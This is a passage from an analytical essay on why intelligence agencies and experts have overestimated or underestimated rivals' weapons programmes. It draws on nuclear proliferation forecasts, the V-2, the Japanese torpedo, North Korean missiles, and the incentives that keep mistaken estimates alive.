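Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of an article they published in 2014, examines American estimates of 16 of the 25 states believed to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. The United States overestimated these programmes much more often than it underestimated them or judged them correctly. In *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago Magazine profile of Montgomery, Koch reports nine overestimates among the 16, in cases from Germany in the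 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s.

Montgomery thinks existing policy often distorts analysis of rivals' capabilities. During the 1990s, when Washington was pursuing diplomacy with North Korea, American agencies generally expected it to produce a few bombs, probably from plutonium. When relations worsened in the early 2000s, the agencies began to warn of a large effort to enrich uranium as well. In 2010 Montgomery doubted that warning. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant, so the warning was better founded than he thought. His wider point may still hold, but the case also shows that new facts can change how accurate an old estimate appears.

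Other surveys also find that forecasts tend to be alarmist. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts and found them far more pessimistic than events warranted, especially the forecasts by independent experts. Forecasters had named every country that eventually built nuclear weapons, but they usually got the date wrong. Yusuf finds a similar pattern in American agencies' estimates of Soviet strategic weapons between 1974 and 1986, when at least 10 of 17 systems entered service later than predicted. But American estimates of Soviet medium-range missiles were too low throughout the Cold War.

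Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by individual national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident and prone to false positives, meaning they too readily accepted false claims as true. But Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence in finished intelligence reports, so individuals' habits may not carry over to reports that colleagues have reviewed.

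### Why the counts disagree

| Work | What counts as one case | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollfrass | A formal estimate of a nuclear programme | Cold War | Mostly correct; since the 1960s, errors mostly underestimates |
| *Misunderestimation* | A country's whole programme | 1940s to 1990s | Mostly overestimates |
| Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* | A judgement about one country's intent | 1957 to 1966 | False alarms at first, then mostly correct |
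| Yusuf | No single unit; a survey of forecasts | 1945 to 2007 | Mostly too pessimistic |

Much of the conflict comes from what researchers count as one case. Suppose an agency writes 20 reports on one country, and 18 are right but two are too alarming. A researcher who scores each report will record a 90 per cent success rate, while one who scores each country may record a single overestimate. Repeated reports can also inflate the number of underestimates. British papers in 1979 and 1980 and an American one in 1982 all missed the same secret Argentine enrichment plant, and these misses could count as several errors or as one.

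The choice of years matters at least as much. Nicholas Miller scored judgements about whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons, taken from National Intelligence Estimates, the joint papers of the American intelligence agencies. Close to 80 per cent of the 199 testable judgements were correct, but that average combines two very different periods. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* gives a success rate of 39 per cent for 1957, 56 per cent for 1958 and 92 per cent for 1960. Only six of the 14 outcomes that analysts treated as certain in 1957 and 1958 happened, compared with 29 of the 31 they treated as certain between 1960 and 1966.

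The direction of error changed too. Miller's percentages imply 18 false alarms and four missed cases in the estimates of 1957 and 1958, but eight false alarms and 13 missed cases in those of 1960 to 1966. Within about three years, the same agencies, writing the same kind of paper, went from mostly overestimating to mildly underestimating. The data behind Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio begin after that change, while Montgomery and Mount include earlier cases. The dates explain only part of the difference between their findings, though, because 13 to 8 is still far from ten to one.

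Studies also need to score capability and intent separately. Many of the false alarms in Miller's data concerned countries such as Canada and Belgium, which could have built a bomb but did not try. Montgomery and Mount studied only states believed to have tried, so their count excludes these false alarms. Most of the overestimation they report must concern how far or how fast a real programme had progressed. An agency could therefore overestimate Canada's interest in building a bomb while underestimating Pakistan's ability to build one, and only a study that covers both kinds of error would show this.

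Vague wording also makes some judgements impossible to score. Miller set aside 54 of them, about a fifth of the total, because they used words such as "could" and "might". Including them would have added false alarms if they were read as warnings, or successes if they were read as trivially true. Scholars also disagree about which countries pursued nuclear weapons, and when Miller switched from one list to another, the success rate fell to 75 per cent.

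The CIA's Abbot Smith tried to score the National Intelligence Estimates at the end of the 1960s and gave up. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, he reckoned that nearly twenty years of them contained at least 25,000 judgements, most of them too easy to deserve credit. He compared the resulting average to that of a major league baseball team playing amateurs. The high success rates Bollfrass reports are open to a similar objection, because nuclear programmes change slowly and an analyst can often be right by repeating last year's answer.

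Smith also doubted that anyone could score sentences without reading the whole estimate. The American estimate of September 1962 never stated that the Soviet Union would "probably" not put missiles in Cuba, but its readers got that impression, and Smith accepted that they were right to. A scorer who left out vague sentences would miss one of the best-known underestimates of the Cold War.

Smith also tried a smaller test. He listed the most important new Soviet weapons and checked whether the American agencies had predicted them in their estimates. They had predicted nearly all of them, but expected some too early and others too late. In 1950 they expected jet medium bombers in 1952, two years too early. In 1954 they expected a Soviet intercontinental missile to be ready for series production in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and it entered service in 1960. Smith chose the list himself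 and was defending his own office, but his test at least leaves out the easy judgements.

These studies do not support a general rule that experts overrate or underrate their rivals. They support a narrower conclusion, that American nuclear estimates too readily predicted new nuclear states in the late 1950s and more often missed them in the 1960s. Public forecasts seem to have stayed too high for longer.

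### Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear powers

The most famous of those forecasts came from President Kennedy on 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes him as "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said he could see a possible world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25. By the end of the 1970s, China and Israel had joined the original four. Even counting India, which had tested a device, and South Africa, which had begun a crash programme in 1973, the total was only eight. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

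*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the forecast to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had sent Kennedy the month before. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others soon afterwards as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Of the eight, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built them, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

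McNamara's memorandum listed motivation separately from technical ability. It put Canada one to two years from a first test, sooner than any other country except China, but described its motivation as very low. Kennedy's public numbers make more sense as a count of countries that might become able to build a bomb than of countries likely to want one. In June 1963 the intelligence agencies also named eight countries with the resources to build a bomb within ten years, but concluded that "there will not be widespread proliferation" in that period, according to declassified estimates published by the National Security Archive (2005).

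Kennedy's words were also closer to a warning than a prediction. According to *The President's News Conference* (1963), a reporter had just asked about the years of failure to agree on a nuclear test ban. McNamara's memorandum likewise compared the spread of weapons with and without a test ban. Under Miller's rules, a statement that something "may" happen would not get a score.

An earlier remark by Kennedy is easier to judge. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him as saying there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations "will have a nuclear capacity" by 1964. Only five had nuclear weapons at the end of that year. If "capacity" meant weapons, he was wrong, and the policies that followed his 1963 warning came too late to explain why so few countries had them.

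Those policies might explain more of the later miss. A forecast is *self-defeating* when people act on it and so prevent what it predicted. Later in 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Washington also proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force to weaken West Germany's interest in having its own, but the force never came into existence. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Lavoy credits President Johnson with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons considerably by making the problem a priority. In a review of current risks, the think tank CNAS (2026) also judges international prevention efforts to have been relatively successful.

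But the June 1963 estimate shows that analysts could foresee limited proliferation before any of these agreements existed. American analysts concluded in 1985 that governments' incentives to seek nuclear weapons had been weaker than their predecessors thought, though they also found that the costs had risen. In *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, Potter makes a related criticism of later predictions that one new nuclear state would set off a chain of others. He argues that many of them rest on assumptions that take little account of research into why countries have given up the bomb.

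The role of prevention probably differs by country. McNamara rated motivation low or very low in Canada, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, so their restraint needs little explanation. Prevention is a more plausible explanation for West Germany. McNamara rated its motivation moderate and put it four to five years from a test, and Miller's appendix names the likely reaction of its allies, above all the United States, as an important restraint. Sweden ran a secret weapons research programme while public opposition grew at home. American policy may have stopped a few countries from building bombs, but it probably does not explain most of the gap between Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states and the actual number.

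Smith recognised that a simple tally would count a sound forecast as a mistake if the forecast prompted the change that made it wrong. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving two figures, one for existing policy and one for a specified change, as McNamara's comparison allowed.

Experts continued to expect nuclear weapons to spread further well beyond the 1960s. Lavoy notes that a 1982 American estimate treated further spread as more a matter of "when rather than if". Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of proliferation* that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that limited what futures they could imagine. This could help explain why independent experts so often made the same mistake even though they had no secret files in common.

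### What went with accurate estimates

Bollfrass found that estimates tended to be better where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons, had stricter inspection rules. Inspectors usually check the accounts of declared sites, but their presence makes other work harder to conceal. Intelligence analysts also used what the inspectors learned. IAEA officials were the first foreigners to visit Argentina's enrichment plant after the government revealed it. Some of the association may arise because governments with less to hide are more likely to accept inspections.

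American and British analysts failed to foresee India's 1974 nuclear test partly because they assumed India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Indian representatives had openly warned that they did not think a peaceful underground explosion would break the supply agreements. British analysts had written in a paper that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but they removed that judgement before sharing the paper with allied agencies.

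Large and complex programmes were harder to judge, and collecting more information about them did not make up for this. Noticing that a country is doing weapons work is easier than judging how far it has got, especially when the same equipment can be used for a power station or a bomb. This is consistent with Miller's work on nuclear energy, which finds that civilian energy programmes make a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected.

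Estimates also tended to be worse for countries that relied heavily on imports. Bollfrass found this surprising, because foreign shipments ought to be easier to track than domestic production. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buying equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Montgomery's work suggests that analysts could also make the opposite error. Libya and Iraq received extensive foreign help and still failed, so an analyst who judged their progress by their purchases, without knowing whether their engineers could make the equipment work, would have overrated them.

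### Why more information was not enough

Extra information about India and Argentina improved descriptions of their facilities more reliably than judgements of their intent, partly because a government may not yet have decided what it wants. Even India's open debate could not show what its leaders intended before they had decided.

Even a good source could mislead analysts. In 1985 West German intelligence passed on an unconfirmed report that India's main nuclear research centre had been ordered to keep working on a thermonuclear weapon. The nuclear establishment was in fact pressing for a weapons capability, and the government had set up a high-level committee to study one. But the prime minister personally opposed nuclear weapons and was probably using the committee to put off their supporters. An analyst who learned more about the committee could easily have become more confident in the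 wrong conclusion.

Governments also deceive foreign officials who try to investigate. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché asked to inspect the secret enrichment site after seeing satellite images. The Argentines camouflaged everything and staged a visit, and he left without talking to anyone. In the Indian case, American agencies failed to use some of the information they had. Their review of the surprise 1974 nuclear test found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports pointing to a test, while intelligence collectors assumed that someone else was mainly responsible for finding hard evidence.

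Miller's data suggest that a more directed effort can improve estimates. In late 1958, after a review of that year's proliferation estimate, the State Department asked its embassies for more reporting on foreign nuclear plans. For the countries that the agencies identified as intelligence targets that year, the Brier score improved from 0.520 (much worse than always giving even odds) to 0.065 in the 1960s. Accuracy improved much less for other countries. The clearest gains came in estimates of American allies such as West Germany, Italy and Japan. New satellites do not explain the change, because they mainly photographed programmes in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea. Miller concludes that the agencies had learned from their early failures.

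## Why does a community's own technical experience mislead it?

More reporting on a rival helps only if the people who receive it believe it, and the CIA's analysts rejected good evidence of large-scale Soviet uranium production. Like General Groves, and Heisenberg in Germany, these analysts were experts in the technology they were judging, and all of them filled gaps in their knowledge of a rival with what they knew from their own work.

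Houghton calls Groves's mistake *mirror-imaging*, a term that also covers assuming that a rival reasons and chooses as one's own side would. Mirror-imaging is often a sensible starting point, because uranium behaves the same way in every country. The CIA's analysts used the American pace to estimate a worst-case date, which was close to the real one. Mirror-imaging does more harm when the rival has found another way to do the work, or can copy what the leader had to invent. It can also fail because the rival wants something different.

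### A rocket and a torpedo that experts thought impossible

British intelligence had received reports of German rocket work since 1939. On 3 October 1942, German engineers successfully launched the liquid-fuelled missile later known as the V-2. By 26 June 1943, the Allies knew of the long-range rocket projects but had only vague information about them. German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943) reproduces a British air intelligence report from that day.

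Three days after that report, Duncan Sandys, the minister leading the British inquiry, showed photographs of the German research station at Peenemünde to a meeting in the Cabinet War Room. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, called a rocket of up to 80 tons absurd and insisted that the Germans had mocked up the objects in the photographs to frighten the British.

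Weapons and Warfare also explains why Cherwell concluded that there was no rocket. A long-range rocket would need enormous thrust at take-off, and he assumed that only a huge charge of solid fuel could supply it. The rocket would therefore have to be very large and would need a gun or a ramp to launch it, and nobody had found either. The argument is coherent if the fuel is solid, but Cherwell dismissed the possibility of liquid fuel, apparently without having studied the pre-war experiments of the American engineer Robert Goddard.

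Cherwell treated good objections to one rocket design as if they applied to all of them. He was right that an 80-ton rocket made little sense, but the Germans were not building one. The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed about 13 tons and took off from a small stand that its crew could move by road.

Sandys avoided part of this mistake by changing his assumption about the fuel, but he kept the idea of a giant rocket. In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (August 1943), he wrote that a range of 200 miles or more was "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new high-energy fuel. He still expected the rocket's size and weight to require firing sites served by rail.

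The link between solid fuel and Cherwell's doubts comes from a popular account, not from minutes of the meeting. Not all British experts shared his doubts. Sandys was fairly certain that the Germans were developing a rocket, R. V. Jones of air intelligence kept an open mind, and the Royal Air Force bombed Peenemünde that August.

The American navy made a similar mistake about a Japanese torpedo. In 1940 a volunteer informant gave the American naval attaché in Tokyo details of the Type 93, which used compressed oxygen. It was faster than any other known torpedo, with a longer range and a larger warhead. Naval intelligence vouched for the source and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons office. The bureau dismissed the report because it believed that Japan could not have a better torpedo than the United States and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use (Cox,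 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*).

Neither the Americans nor the British had mastered oxygen technology, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009). The bureau's engineers knew that oxygen was hazardous, but not that the Japanese had learned to manage the hazard. American commanders did not recognise the Japanese torpedo's range, so they made tactical errors through almost the whole Solomon Islands campaign.

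The bureau's other reason for rejecting the report, that Japan could not be ahead, had nothing to do with oxygen, so it might have rejected the report even if its own engineers had no experience of the problem. Neglect of Japan is a poor explanation for its misjudgment. Pyke (2017) notes that the United States had treated Japan as a main rival since 1918 and aimed most of its intelligence effort at Japan, yet still failed to appreciate the threat from Japanese air power in 1941.

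### Did German airships miss British radar for the same reason?

A possible German parallel comes from 1939, when a Zeppelin flew along the British coast to find out whether the tall masts there belonged to a radar system. There is only weak evidence for the popular story that it missed the signals because its crew expected the British to use the same frequencies as German radar, and published accounts disagree even about which airship flew.

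General Wolfgang Martini, the head of the German air force's signals service, ordered the flights. According to *First Airborne Elint Collection?*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, he suspected that the masts were for radar and thought the British might be using different wavelengths from Germany's. If so, he had considered the possibility that the Germans missed in the story. His technicians heard only an unidentified crackle on the first flight, in May, and a second flight in August also failed.

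Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system* gives another explanation. The British stations' continuous signals flooded the airship's receivers, and the operators took them for interference, perhaps from the electricity grid. Ernst Breuning, who took part in the flights, blamed Martini's own powerful test transmissions. He recalled that they had drowned out the receivers at wavelengths of 10 to 12 metres, where the British were transmitting, and that he had repeatedly asked Martini to stop.

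An account from the publisher Pen & Sword comes closest to the popular story. In it, German technicians picked up signals at 10 to 13 metres, unlike any wavelength in their own radar research. They drew no conclusion from the signals, so even in this account they did not rule out radar. The Germans may have failed to recognise British radar because it was unlike theirs, but interference could explain the failure just as well.

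### North Korea and the Cold War timetable

An analyst who knows what a rival is building can still get the date wrong. In early 2017 American intelligence agencies told the new Trump administration that North Korea was probably at least four years from a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. One official remembered estimates of 2020 or perhaps 2022. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile that July and another in November with a range of about 8,100 miles, enough to reach anywhere in the United States.

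Senior intelligence officials later explained in WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*, a New York Times report, that they had assumed North Korea would need about as long to solve the problems of rocketry as other countries had during the Cold War. Those countries had done much of the work by trial and error, but North Korea had computer modelling and old Soviet engine designs, which one official said could be put on a thumb drive. It almost certainly also had help from a handful of freelance experts from the former Soviet Union.

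The agencies had also watched North Korea test eight intermediate-range missiles in 2016, seven of which blew up or broke apart, possibly in part because of American sabotage. That October Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, stopped those tests and switched to a more reliable engine that seems to have come from a parallel programme. The earlier failures were a poor guide to that engine's progress.

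Earlier forecasts had erred the other way. In 2000 the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, thought North Korea would most likely have a nuclear missile able to hit American cities by 2015. In early 2011 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the country was within five years of being able to fire a long-range missile. Judged by the tests of 2017, the first forecast was about two years too early and the second one to two years too early, while the estimates from early 2017 were about three to five years too late. The visible failures and early doubts about whether Kim would survive in power probably also contributed to this change, since a fixed habit of applying Cold War timetables would not explain it by itself.

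The officials also admitted to misjudging intent. Kim gave the weapons programme a higher priority than his father or grandfather had, and nobody has separated the effect of this from that of the technical shortcuts. The officials were explaining the miss in hindsight, and a spokesman for the director of national intelligence disputed that there had been one, saying North Korea's progress was within the range of recent projections.

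The size of the error also depends on what counts as success. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued after the 2017 tests that North Korea needed at least two more years and several more tests to perfect a weapon that could threaten American cities. By that standard, an estimate of 2020 was quite accurate.

A community's own timetable is likely to be a better guide to a rival's progress when the community spent most of that time on work the rival must repeat. The Soviet Union had American bomb secrets, but it still had to mine uranium and build reactors. If the community spent most of its time discovering a design that rivals can now obtain, its timetable will probably overestimate how long they need. Even then, the design saves rivals only some of the work, because they still have to acquire *tacit knowledge*, the skill learned by practice that documents do not fully convey.

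### The biological weapons that America had given up

People can also judge a rival's abilities correctly and then assume that it will do what they would do themselves. In November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the US biological weapons programme, and his administration destroyed the weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet officials believed that the United States was ahead in fields such as genetics and assumed that it would cheat. The Soviet Union then violated the convention and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

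The American announcement might have looked like a trick to someone in Moscow who would not have given up such weapons. A failed search for an American programme would not have settled the matter, since a secret one would be hard to find, so the belief that one existed could survive without any evidence. The mistake was mainly about intent, since American biologists could certainly have developed such weapons, but it led Soviet officials to credit the United States with an arsenal it no longer had.

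The evidence for this case is much weaker than for the torpedo or North Korea. Belfield gives it one paragraph and suggests only that the belief that the Americans were cheating was part of the reason for the Soviet programme. Officials who wanted the weapons anyway had an obvious motive to claim this, and even those who sincerely believed it may not have been mirror-imaging. They were if they thought "we would keep ours, so they will", because that treats Americans as similar to themselves. But they could have reached the same conclusion by thinking that capitalist governments were uniquely dishonest, which treats Americans as different.

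### What American officers noticed between the wars

Experience also affects what people look for. In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), the strategist Thomas Mahnken examined how well American army and navy intelligence followed military innovation in Japan, Germany and Britain from 1918 to 1941. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003) summarises the patterns Mahnken drew from nine case studies. The agencies were more likely to follow established weapons than to search for new ones. They were also more likely to notice small improvements to weapons proven in war than ideas nobody had tried in combat, and they found it easier to spot innovation in fields their own services were exploring than in fields they had ignored or rejected.

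Mahnken found a mixed record where earlier studies had found general incompetence. American attachés had good relations with German officers and learned some of Germany's most closely held secrets. What they learned about German and British forces helped shape the doctrine and organisation of American tank units. Observers of Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft while the US Marines were working on landings themselves. But the Americans never properly understood German air doctrine or Germany's ballistic and cruise missiles.

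The missiles fit Mahnken's pattern well, because the American services had nothing like them. German air doctrine fits less well, since American airmen thought about air power constantly. Secrecy also differed between countries and between weapons, and Mahnken blames it for part of the American failure in Japan. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of a service's interests from those of a rival's secrecy. The agencies also failed in two different ways, sometimes missing an innovation completely and sometimes collecting accurate information without seeing why it mattered.

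Looking for familiar weapons may also lead to overestimates. The bomber gap may be an example, since heavy bombers were central to the American air force but mattered much less to Soviet leaders.

### MacKenzie's certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) proposes a curve that plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the technical knowledge, because they have seen the failed tests and the judgement calls behind each figure. It falls to its lowest point, the "trough", among people one step away, who use the figures and support the programme. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the institutions involved or prefer another technology.

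Donald MacKenzie's main evidence concerns the accuracy of American nuclear missiles, the subject of his earlier book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). A 1980 essay in The New York Review of Books explains why accuracy was so hard to establish. A long-range missile steers only while its engines are burning, and afterwards the warhead coasts. The guidance system cannot measure gravity separately from the missile's own acceleration, so engineers have to program in the variations in gravity along the route. The Air Force tested its missiles by firing them west from California to the Marshall Islands, and engineers adjusted the instruments until the warheads landed close to the target. In a war, the missiles would fly north over the pole, a route nobody had tested.

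A tight group of test shots shows little about a missile's accuracy on another route. Officially, half of the Minuteman III missile's warheads would land within 200 yards of the target. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised presidents, pointed out that firing a missile over a new range could shift the centre of the landing points. Suppose the warheads scatter around that centre in the usual bell-shaped way, with half of them within 200 yards of it. If the centre is 200 yards from the target, only about 31 per cent will land within 200 yards of the target, and if it is 400 yards away, about 7 per cent will.

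An Air Force colonel in the Pentagon office for strategic systems replied that such factors were unimportant "if we have done our homework right". Arthur Cruikshank, the general who took over the Minuteman programme in 1966, had received similar assurances in briefings that the programme was in great shape. By January 1967 he was telling senior officials that about 40 per cent of the new missiles were out of action because their guidance systems had failed. Although his problem was reliability rather than accuracy, it shows how doubts can disappear as information moves away from the people doing the work.

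Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, was at the far end of the certainty trough. He supported bombers and made the supposed inaccuracy of missiles a campaign issue. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), uses his case to criticise the curve for combining closeness to the technical work and political loyalty on its horizontal axis. Goldwater's doubts may have come more from his preference for bombers than from his distance from the technical work.

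Other people are hard to place on the curve. As defence secretary, James Schlesinger relied on the missile accuracy figures and ran the institution that produced them, so he should have been confident in them. But in secret testimony in 1974 he told senators that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in a real war. Lahsen found that climate scientists were also hard to place, because it was often unclear who produced a model and who only used it. Model builders were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the models' faults.

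Evidence from computing also supports the curve. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) observes that designers of safety-critical systems have generally thought computers dangerous and added safeguards, while users who trust the machines completely can make them less safe. But the curve describes how confident people are, not who is right. Nobody had fired the missiles over the pole, so the doubters could not prove their case either.

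The curve also describes confidence in a community's own technology. It is relevant to rivals partly because, according to the 1980 essay, Americans based many of their assumptions about Soviet missile accuracy on American test results. Officials who trusted those results could therefore conclude that Soviet missiles were able to destroy American ones in their silos. This fear helped to justify the MX, a mobile missile programme with an official cost of 34 billion dollars.

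### Why closeness can produce either error

People who build a technology know their own difficulties with it but rarely see a rival's. If the rival displays a finished product, they compare its success with their own setbacks and may think it is further ahead than it is. Sputnik showed Americans what Soviet rockets could do, but not how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. If the rival shows nothing, they may imagine it struggling with the same problems they had, as Groves did when he thought about the factories the Soviet Union would need. Visible failures can also lead them to underestimate a rival, as seems to have happened with North Korea.

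Experts' estimates also depend on which difficulties they have already met. They may credit a rival with the steps they found easy and expect delays at the steps they found hard. Arthur Compton's estimates fit this pattern. When he overestimated Germany in 1942, his own laboratory was doing well with the physics, but the United States was only beginning the enormous work of production. By 1948, when he underestimated the Soviet Union, he knew how much work production had taken. His change of view does not prove the point, because he may also have had a higher opinion of German scientists than of Soviet ones, and his 1942 warning suited his own programme.

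People one step from the work may instead accept an engineer's estimate of a rival without hearing the doubts that came with it. They will then repeat the estimate with more confidence than the engineer had, whether it is too high or too low. This added confidence can make either error harder to correct, but it doesn't determine which one occurs.

### Telling the explanations apart

A wrong predicted date doesn't by itself show which assumption caused the error. Working papers that the analysts wrote before the outcome was known would be much better evidence than their later recollections.

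| Possible explanation | What the papers should contain | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts assumed the rival was using their own design | Requirements that apply to only one design, such as a large launcher | Evidence of another design |
| They assumed the rival needed as long as they had | A date calculated from the history of their own project | Evidence of what the rival can copy or buy |
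| They assumed the rival would choose as they would | A sound judgement of what the rival could do, with a wrong guess about what it had decided | Evidence of the decision, such as orders or budgets |
| They looked mainly for what they worked on themselves | Few questions or reports about the technology | A direct request to look for it |

The torpedo does not fit the last explanation, because the Bureau of Ordnance had an accurate report from a source naval intelligence trusted. The Bureau's engineers rejected the technology, the idea that Japan could have mastered it, or both. An agency could distinguish between these reasons by giving two groups of engineers the same technical description and telling only one group which country it came from. If both groups called the weapon impossible, their technical experience would be the likely cause. If only the group told it was Japanese did so,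 the cause would be their opinion of Japan.

The papers behind accurate estimates are also relevant, because analysts who correctly predicted a rival's progress may also have assumed that it would use their design or keep to their timetable. If these assumptions are just as common in accurate estimates as in inaccurate ones, they cannot explain why the inaccurate ones failed.

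## Why do institutions keep mistaken estimates alive?

Some mistaken estimates last for years, even though new evidence should eventually correct an analyst who has assumed the wrong fuel or the wrong timetable. In 1972 American intelligence agencies forecast that a new Soviet heavy bomber would enter service in 1978. According to Garthoff, they kept pushing the date back until the bomber appeared in 1988, and only in very small numbers. People often have reasons to prefer a high or a low estimate that have little to do with its accuracy, and sometimes those reasons are good.

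### When it makes sense to lean one way

A laboratory that underrates a competitor may lose its market, while one that overrates the competitor may only waste some money by rushing. If an analyst there has to report a single figure for how far the competitor lags behind, it should be shorter than the middle of their estimated range. How much shorter depends on the costs of the two errors.

Let *a* be the loss from each month by which the reported lag is too long, which underrates the rival, and *b* the loss from each month by which it is too short, which overrates the rival. Suppose the analyst is considering reporting a lag of *r* and believes the true lag has probability *p* of being shorter. They can then ask what would happen if they raised *r* slightly.

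- If the true lag is shorter than *r*, the report already underrates the rival, and each month added to *r* costs another *a*.
- If the true lag is longer than *r*, the report overrates the rival, and each month added to *r* saves *b*.

Each added month therefore changes the expected loss by *a* × *p* − *b* × (1 − *p*). The analyst should keep raising *r* while this is negative and stop when it reaches zero, which happens at *p* = *b*/(*a* + *b*). The figure with the lowest expected loss is thus the *b*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the analyst's beliefs, meaning the value with that much probability below it.

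If the lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, and underrating the rival does three times as much harm as overrating it (*a* = 3*b*), then *b*/(*a* + *b*) is 1/4. A quarter of the range lies below 3 months, so the analyst should report 3 months rather than the midpoint of 6. The expected harm is 4.5*b* for a report of 3 months and 6*b* for a report of 6. The best report would be 6 months if the two errors were equally harmful, and 9 months if overrating were three times as harmful.

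Cold War estimators reasoned in much the same way without the algebra. Garthoff writes that they thought underestimating the worst threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean too much insurance. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* connects this habit to a school of international relations theory that regards worst-case assumptions as "prudent insurance". But an overestimate is a minor error only if *b* is small. If the rival responds to the extra weapons by building more of its own, *b* includes the cost of an arms race.

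Garthoff observes that nobody directly asked whether American policy should prepare for the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That was for policymakers to decide, but intelligence officers sometimes decided it for them by hedging their estimates towards the worst plausible case.

### How a cautious figure becomes a false one

The error starts when someone reads the 3 months as a best guess. Suppose the laboratory's director takes it as the middle of a range from 0 to 6 months and, applying the same caution, halves it to plan for a lag of 1.5 months. A minister who hears that figure and does the same will plan for about three weeks. Both act sensibly given what they heard, but the evidence still points to a lag of around 6 months.

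The cautious figure will also look biased to anyone who later checks it against the outcome. In this example, the rival will be slower than reported three times out of four, and the figure will overestimate the rival by three months on average. The analyst can avoid both problems by reporting beliefs and advice separately: "probably about 6 months, possibly anything up to 12, and we suggest planning for 3".

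Adding up cautious estimates makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose a rival has ten missile programmes, each equally likely to produce any number of missiles from 0 to 100, and missing one missile is three times as bad as counting one that does not exist. The analyst should then report 75 for each programme. The ten reports add up to 750 missiles, but the expected total is 500. If the programmes' results are independent, the chance that the rival produces 750 or more is only about one in 400.

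In 1982 CIA analysts found a problem behind US intelligence agencies' repeated overestimates of Soviet strategic modernisation. The forecasts for individual weapons often looked reasonable, but together they would have required a massive and very unlikely increase in Soviet spending. Even the low projections were too high. The analysts could not tell which programmes to cut, so by 1986 they had developed a method that used thousands of simulations to produce a more realistic total. The head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's estimate, but it was not included. The overestimates continued, and deliberate caution may not have been their only cause.

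### Budgets, secrecy and careers

The US armed services helped write the estimates that influenced their own budgets. During the missile gap debate, the Air Force, which had its own missiles and bombers to fund, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. In the 1970s, Air Force intelligence argued that a new Soviet medium bomber, the Backfire, could threaten the United States. The CIA thought it was meant for targets near the Soviet Union, and the Soviets eventually deployed it that way.

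Officials can also keep using a figure after analysts have abandoned it. From 1976 the agencies estimated that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, and both the Carter and Reagan administrations used this to argue that America was falling behind. In 1982 CIA analysts concluded that the true rate had been about 2 per cent, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. The new figures quietly reached Congress the following year. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, stopped mentioning the subject. His department meanwhile published *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet based on real intelligence that, in Garthoff's account, the department selected and embellished to make the threat look larger.

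Budget interests do not explain every error. In 1964 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. The Air Force dissented with a forecast of 600 to 900, and the actual number was 1,371. The service with perhaps the most to gain from a large Soviet force had underestimated it by at least a third. Analysts in the Air Force and the other agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack.

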